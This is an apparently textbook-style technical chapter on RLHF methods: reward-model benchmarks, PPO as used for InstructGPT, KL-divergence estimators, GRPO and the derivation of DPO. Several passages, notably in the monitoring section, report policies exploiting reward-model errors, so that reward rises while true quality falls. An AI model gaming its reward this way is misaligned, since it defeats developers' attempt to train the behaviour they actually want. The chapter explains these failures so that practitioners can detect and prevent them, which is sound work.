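Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs when it only has to choose among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 for a benchmark of calls to software tools.

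The relationship is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark gave similarly good ones. Results depended more on whether the reward model matched the policy. They dropped sharply when the two started from different base models or were trained on different sets of prompts, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, which seems safer than downloading the finished reward model.

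*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that equally accurate reward models could yield policies of very different quality, and that accuracy predicted results better for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

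*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances by reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt, with likelier responses counting for more.

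In the earlier toy case, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 2, 1 and −1 and the average is 1.5, the variance is 0.85. Suppose another reward model gives them 2, 2, 1.99 and 1.98, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. It ranks everything correctly, but the variance is only 0.00004. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push on a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For A, which has a probability of 0.5, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 with the second, so the policy would barely change with the second.

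Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They compressed the true scores without changing their order to create a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but had low variance. They also trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a standard dataset, and put all the scores on a common scale.

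| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

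The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with real improvement and accuracy had a negative one, while an average of the two reached 0.94. These correlations come from only seven rewards, one of which the researchers had designed to work badly for training, so the exact values mean little. The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall, as the policy exploited their errors.

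High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, so a single leaderboard cannot identify the best reward model for every policy. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but nearly the same score to all of another's.

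Some ranking errors may be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy first moves almost all its probability to the mediocre response and then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to not penalize errors on responses that score below the policy's average, since training would seldom reinforce those. In tests with 13 reward models and four small language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

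Accuracy still matters. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic judges that check responses to science questions against a list of criteria. The judge that agreed better with reference labels also trained the better policy (0.64 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), although that judge was about a fifth the size of the other.

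Reward models with similar benchmark scores can still produce very different results in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a rationale before giving a verdict, and found that they scored about the same on three benchmarks. It then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed.

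Before a long training run, a team can sample perhaps ten responses per prompt from its own policy, check how much the reward model's scores vary, and have people compare some of the pairs. This tests the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on the kind of responses that training will use. A short trial run, graded by people or by a judge not used in training, costs more but is more informative than any of these measures.

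## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

InstructGPT's third training step needed no new human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 customer prompts, had the model answer them, and used the reward model's scores to decide which answers to make more likely. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had developed in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. Training started from a model already fine-tuned for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. A frozen copy of this starting model served as the reference model.

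### One round of training

Each round begins with 512 prompts, to which the policy writes one response each. The reward model scores every response.

The training code then subtracts the KL penalty. Every token costs β times its log-ratio, so the penalties for a whole response add up to β times the response's log-ratio:

net reward = r(x, y) − β × log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

InstructGPT was trained with β = 0.02. At this value, a response with a reward of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 15 would have a penalty of 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, which leaves 0.9. A log-ratio of 15 means that the policy is over three million times as likely as the reference model to write this response, but over 200 tokens that is an average increase of only 8% per token. A second response with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 80 would have a penalty of 1.6, which leaves 0.4. Training therefore favours the first response, even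 though it has a lower reward.

A net reward of 0.9 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore needs a value model, a network that takes the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the value model predicted 0.6 and the response received 0.9, the advantage is 0.3, and PPO makes the response more likely.

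The value model makes a new prediction after every token, which helps assign credit within a response. Suppose it predicts 0.5 after "The flight leaves at" and 1.1 after the policy adds "nine". The jump suggests that "nine" was a good choice. PPO usually blends such jumps with the final result, a method called generalised advantage estimation. The jumps are less noisy than the final result, but they are only as reliable as the value model. It learns during the same run by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

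Finally, PPO updates the policy. For each token it compares the current probability with the probability when the policy wrote the response. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, PPO maximises

min (ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the expression stops increasing once the probability reaches 0.36, and the token no longer contributes to the policy update. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.24. When a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, PPO still raises its probability, even when the ratio is below 0.8.

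InstructGPT split each batch of 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and made one update per group. At the first update on each batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip can affect only the seven after it. The whole run used 256,000 responses, which made 500 batches and 4,000 updates.

The clip restrains movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty restrains movement away from the frozen reference model. A policy could stay within the clip range in all 500 batches and still end up very far from where it started.

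### The pretraining term

PPO made InstructGPT worse at several standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by continuing some ordinary pretraining during reinforcement learning, a variant they call PPO-ptx. Its full objective is

E[r(x, y) − β × log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + γ × E[log π(z)]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the policy's responses y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. The weight γ was 27.8. The run used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

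The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
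| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance in these tests, but it recovered less when the prompts contained no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 with PPO, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss, since the model trained with SFT alone scored 15.8.

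Increasing β instead did not work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising it to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require.

### What InstructGPT achieved

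The results date from 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to make it follow instructions. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

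These comparisons measure the combined effect of all three steps of the pipeline, and GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. The best evidence for the second and third steps is that labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. The separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

On tasks such as summarisation, where a response should use only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made up content in 41% of responses and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request, and two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that too many factors were involved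 to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility.

All this cost little compared with pretraining. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Choosing β

Without a KL penalty, a policy can earn a high reward with text that nobody would want. When Ziegler and colleagues omitted the penalty while training a model to write cheerful continuations, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score sensibly and preserves some variety.

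In theory, the best policy for a given β multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the toy case from the first section, β = 1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 64%, 26%, 9% and 1%. With β = 0.02, C and D fall to almost zero, while A and B stay in the same ratio, at 71% and 29%. Rewards and β enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β value from another project is therefore of little use unless the two reward models have similar scales.

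Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with β between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ratings with β at either 0 or 2. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end with quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β. If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the policy has drifted too far, and the controller raises β by 2%, the maximum for one step. It lowers β in the same way when the divergence is below the target.

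Some developers instead periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each reset lets the policy move further, and in theory k rounds of training with a fixed β are equivalent to one long round with β/k. In practice, resets may work better than lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two methods gave similar scores on the reward model, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

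### Why PPO is hard to run

PPO keeps four models in memory, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The policy and the value model take up the most memory because both are being trained, so the hardware must also hold their gradients and the optimiser's records. For models with 7 billion parameters, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that PPO needs about 280 gigabytes, compared with 126 for SFT, before counting the intermediate results of each computation. The value model also adds to training time. In a test on eight A100 GPUs, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured a typical PPO step at 582 seconds, including 151 spent updating the value model.

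PPO is also sensitive to its settings. Without the pretraining term, every run of the two smaller InstructGPT models diverged when the learning rate exceeded 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found training unstable at batch sizes of 128 and 2,048. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested many common stabilising tricks on a 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling and clipping the rewards helped for a while, but only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long.

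Errors in the value model directly affect the policy updates. If it predicts a reward of 1.5 on prompts where the policy usually gets 0.9, even a better-than-usual response with a reward of 1.2 gets a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that the value model's loss rose sharply before or during each collapse, so this loss is worth monitoring.

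### What to log, and what failure looks like

| Quantity | What it measures | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Drift from the reference model | A sudden acceleration, or an average that stays below zero |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability over next tokens | A fall towards zero, or an abrupt rise |
| Response length | Average number of tokens | Steady growth, or a sudden drop |
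| Reward, before the penalty | The reward model's opinion | A sudden drop, or a rise that people don't agree with |
| Value loss | Error in the value model's predictions | A sharp rise |

If the average KL estimate stays negative, there is probably a fault in the code or the sampling, since the true divergence is never negative.

Some runs fail abruptly. The policy starts refusing prompts or stopping mid-sentence, the average response gets shorter, and the reward drops. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that models did not recover after such a drop, so it is sensible to stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

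Other runs fail while the main training curves look normal. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. The warning signs were a change in KL divergence, longer responses and lower perplexity, which means the policy had become more certain of its own text. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a similar run with verifiable rewards, in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

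*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reinforcement learning always made responses longer than those of the SFT model, even with measures to prevent it. Penalising length often stopped the reward from improving at all. Some growth in length is therefore normal, and only reading the responses shows whether the extra text is useful.

### A sign error that produced fluent text

Ziegler and colleagues describe a failure that most of these curves would not have shown. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They say this would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. In effect, the model maximised −r minus the usual penalty.

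The labellers' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the sign of the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

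The text was fluent and the KL penalty was working, so entropy and KL divergence may both have looked normal. The flipped reward would even have appeared to improve steadily. Passing a few obviously good and bad responses through the complete reward calculation before training and reading some samples during the first hour are quick checks that would probably have caught the error.

### Estimating the KL divergence

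Three ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples are common. If ℓ is the log-ratio of a sampled response or token, they are:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ² / 2
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

For the mild shift in the toy case, where the four probabilities become 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, they give these values:

| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
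| C | −0.51 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| D | −1.20 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Average, weighted by the policy | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Both k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence on average. k3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so it is a good choice for monitoring. Many developers have also used it for training, but an estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

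The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. InstructGPT subtracted k1 from the reward, where it was just a number that made a response more or less attractive. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating the estimate in the loss usually gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses the policy samples.

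With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is zero. Because probabilities sum to one, the gradients from different responses cancel out on average over the policy's own samples. The penalty still appears in the logs, but it adds only noise to training. With k3 in the loss, the policy does move back towards the reference model, but the gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which leads to a different final policy. In the toy case with β = 1, the wrong answer D would keep a probability of 2.6% instead of 0.6%. The average value of k2 differs slightly from the true KL divergence, but its gradient is correct for a single choice. In a sequence of tokens, even a correct gradient for each token is incomplete, because it ignores how that token affects later ones.

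In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient; stable, with the best results | Average gradient of zero; some runs unstable |
| k3 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient; stable, with weaker results |

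With β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by a relative 6% in mathematics and 19% in college physics, chemistry and biology. The other model gained more in mathematics than in the sciences. The calculations apply to any reward, but these experiments don't show how large the gain would be with a reward model fitted to preferences.

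Putting k3 in the loss may be less safe than those runs suggest. Its gradient weights each token by π_ref/π, which has no upper limit. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy now gives it 0.01%, the weight is 1,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates that gradually degraded the model's output to such weights. To correct this, DeepSeek multiplied the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Shah and colleagues saw no such instability, even with samples from an outdated policy, but their runs lasted a few hundred steps, compared with thousands for DeepSeek's. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also reports severe gradient spikes with k3 in the loss and steady training with k2, though for diffusion language models.

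For a new run, a good choice is to subtract k1 from the reward, as InstructGPT did, and use k3 only for logging. Teams should also check their software's defaults, since Tang and Munos found the faulty versions in several widely used open-source projects.

### GRPO and other simpler algorithms

Much recent work has dropped the value model. The best-known replacement for PPO is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction.

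Suppose four responses to a prompt receive rewards of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting the average, 1.0, leaves 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.68, which gives advantages of 1.47, 0.29, −0.59 and −1.18. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO is otherwise close to PPO, including the clipped update, but it normally puts the KL estimate in the loss.

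Removing the value model cuts the memory estimate for 7-billion-parameter models in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* from 280 gigabytes to 140. That figure leaves out the reward model, which would add about 14 gigabytes. But GRPO needs more responses per prompt, as Lambert points out, and it can't identify which part of a response was good. If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

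The original GRPO formula has two problems. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so rewards of 1.01 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as rewards of 2 and 0, even if the reward model's preference is mostly noise. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so a bad response is penalized less per token if it is long. *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias towards longer responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 no longer divides by the standard deviation, although its published formula still divides by length.

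A closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. In the example, the best response has a baseline of (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33. Shah and colleagues used RLOO with five responses per prompt.

GRPO became popular for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but it works with any reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned reasoning, the use of software tools and human preferences in a single stage of GRPO. For general requests, the reward came from a model that judged each response against criteria written for that prompt. GRPO's updates against wrong answers can also make correct ones less likely. Like PPO, it needs a reward model to train on preferences, and it needs new responses throughout training.

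## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model and without generating new responses. Rafailov and colleagues made this possible by rewriting the RLHF objective. Much as in SFT, the training code works through a fixed dataset, computes the probability of each response and adjusts the policy's parameters.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

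For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This assumes that a single reward function r describes what people want and that KL divergence is a suitable measure of drift.

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit into one average. Because r equals β × log exp(r/β), the reward can also move inside the logarithm:

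−β × E[log (π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is the response's reference probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values don't sum to one. Their sum over all possible responses is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

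β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt. This step assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a real network can do only approximately. It also assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

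Knowing the formula for the best policy does not make it easy to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log (π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the toy case from the first section, with β = 1, Z is 5.75 and its logarithm is 1.75. Adding 1.75 to each log-ratio recovers the original rewards:

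| Response | Reference probability | Best probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.642 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.095 | −0.75 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.006 | −2.75 | −1 |

The best policy's log-ratios therefore contain all the information in the rewards except for one constant, β × log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so for two responses to the same prompt the constant cancels:

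P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β × log (π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β × log (π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

For A and C, the difference is 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the same as before. The cancellation depends on the Bradley–Terry model, and for cyclic preferences the equation has no solution.

Nobody knows π_opt, but the equation shows how it would predict people's choices. The last step is to put the policy being trained in its place and adjust the parameters until the policy predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. With ℓ for a response's log-ratio, the loss for one pair is

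loss = −log σ(β × ℓ_chosen − β × ℓ_rejected)

The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin. The loss is the same as the reward model's loss in the InstructGPT pipeline, except that DPO scores a response as β times its log-ratio. This score is called the implicit reward, and the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent that can be written as β times a log-ratio, so restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. In the toy case, the equivalent rewards are 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −2.75. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the loss from pairs to whole rankings.

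A policy that minimises this loss is also the best policy for RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and there are unlimited comparisons covering every response (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so this result does not establish whether the two methods agree in practice.

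### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log π(y_chosen | x) − gradient of log π(y_rejected | x))

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. Like the slope of the reward model's loss, it is above 0.5 for a pair the policy ranks wrongly and below 0.5 for one it ranks correctly.

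Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +1, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −1. The chosen response is then 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one is 2.7 times less likely. The implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.55, the loss is 0.60 and the weight is 0.45. The table compares this pair with others.

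| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| −10 | −30 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Every pair starts in the first row, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The last two rows have the same loss, even though the chosen response has become much less likely in one of them, so likelihood displacement can go unnoticed.

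The reference model's probabilities never change, and they affect the update only through the weight, which shrinks as the policy moves away from them in the desired direction. A larger β makes it shrink faster. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.05 when the two log-ratios differ by 29. With β = 0.5, it does so when they differ by 6. *LSC-DPO* (2026) finds that the way the weight changes depends strongly on β, and proposes a training rule that controls the weight directly.

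The weight can also make DPO push hardest on mislabelled pairs. If an annotator marked the wrong response as better, but the policy has learned the right ranking from similar pairs, the mislabelled pair has a negative margin and a weight that can approach 1.

### What happens without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of every chosen response and lowers that of every rejected one, without weighting the pairs. In some runs they used a constant factor to reduce the effect of the rejected responses. The method worked well enough on a simple task, writing positive film reviews, for them to include it in their comparison.

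The method's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into repetition. For a post by a man whose girlfriend had not answered his texts, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" until the end. Another summary mentioned an old woman tripping before falling into the same repetition. The researchers left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were mostly meaningless.

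They blame the unlimited reduction of the rejected responses' probabilities. A log-probability has no lower bound, so cutting a probability from one in ten to one in a hundred improves the unweighted objective by 2.3, and cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion improves it by another 2.3. Training can keep improving the objective this way indefinitely while damaging everything else the model has learned. In DPO, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.14 as the rejected response's probability falls from one in ten to one in a billion, if the chosen response's probability is unchanged and β is 0.1.

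This is the main early evidence that the weight keeps DPO stable, though it consists of two sample outputs without scores. Removing the weight also removes the reference model from training, so the test can't separate their effects. But the explanation is convincing, and NPO, a later method for training on rejected responses alone, relies on a similar weight.

### Setting up a run

The standard procedure has four steps:

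1. Fine-tune a model on written examples and save a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from this model, and have people or an AI judge choose the better one.
3. Compute the log-probability of every response under the reference model.
4. Train the policy on the pairs, computing its own log-probabilities afresh for each batch.

The responses in a public preference dataset usually come from another model. If that model is available, it should be the reference. Otherwise, a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses serves as both the reference and the starting point for the policy. This fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the responses. Without it, the reference might assign very low probability to both responses in a pair, and training would mostly adjust probabilities for text that the policy never generates.

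The third step is needed only once, since neither the reference model nor the dataset changes. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, stored these log-probabilities in advance so that the reference model didn't take up memory during training. Its code also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately. The two changes saved a lot of memory and left the training loss nearly the same. A DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, while a comparable PPO run took about 28 hours on two.

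### Settings

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 pairs for most experiments, with β = 0.5 for summarisation. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still calls β = 0.1 and that learning rate the standard choices. Two large open projects, *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* (2025), used quite different values. Both also divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, a variant known as length-normalised DPO.

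| Work | Model sizes | Loss | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Up to 6 billion parameters | Standard | 0.1 or 0.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Tulu 3* | 8 and 70 billion | Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Olmo 3* | 7 and 32 billion | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Dividing the log-ratio by the response's length reduces the effective β. For a response of 250 tokens, a β of 5 becomes 5/250 = 0.02 for the whole log-ratio. This is lower than the usual 0.1, so the larger β doesn't mean a stronger tie to the reference model. Anyone copying a value of β needs to check which version of the loss it belongs to.

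One pass over the data is usually enough, and more can make the model worse. In early tests for *Tulu 3*, the SFT model averaged 55.7 across benchmarks. One pass of length-normalised DPO raised the average to 57.3, but three passes with the same settings lowered it to 53.4. *Olmo 3* also used a single pass, over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs.

The most thorough study of these settings is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the one with the best settings would beat the one with the worst in about 84% of comparisons judged by another language model. The one with the worst settings was also worse than the SFT model it started from.

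The loss on held-out pairs is a poor basis for choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest validation loss gave results about halfway between the best and the worst, on average. At the smallest size, they gave the worst chat performance. One reason is that β is part of the loss, so changing β changes the loss even if the policy stays the same. But the loss was also unreliable for comparing runs with the same β.

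Settings from another project are also a poor guide. The best learning rate tended to fall as models grew, though not steadily. At 4 billion parameters, the settings that had worked best at 1.7 billion gave the worst overall result of those compared. For the two largest models, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst of nine for another. The best values of β and the learning rate also depend on each other, so it makes sense to tune them together. In *GAW-PO* (2026), with a relatively high learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, standard DPO worked best with β near 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that.

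Short trial runs can narrow the choice with less compute. In the Qwen3 experiments, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. Still, a team could reasonably try several settings for a third of the run, test the models on the tasks it cares about, and finish only the best two or three.

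### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments made DPO popular because it seemed to do at least as well as PPO and was much simpler. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments are now mostly of historical interest.

The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the reward could be measured exactly. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, used the classifier to rank them and trained GPT-2 Large on the resulting pairs. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's. In theory both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO presumably scored lower because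 it optimised that objective less well.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. The experiment used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

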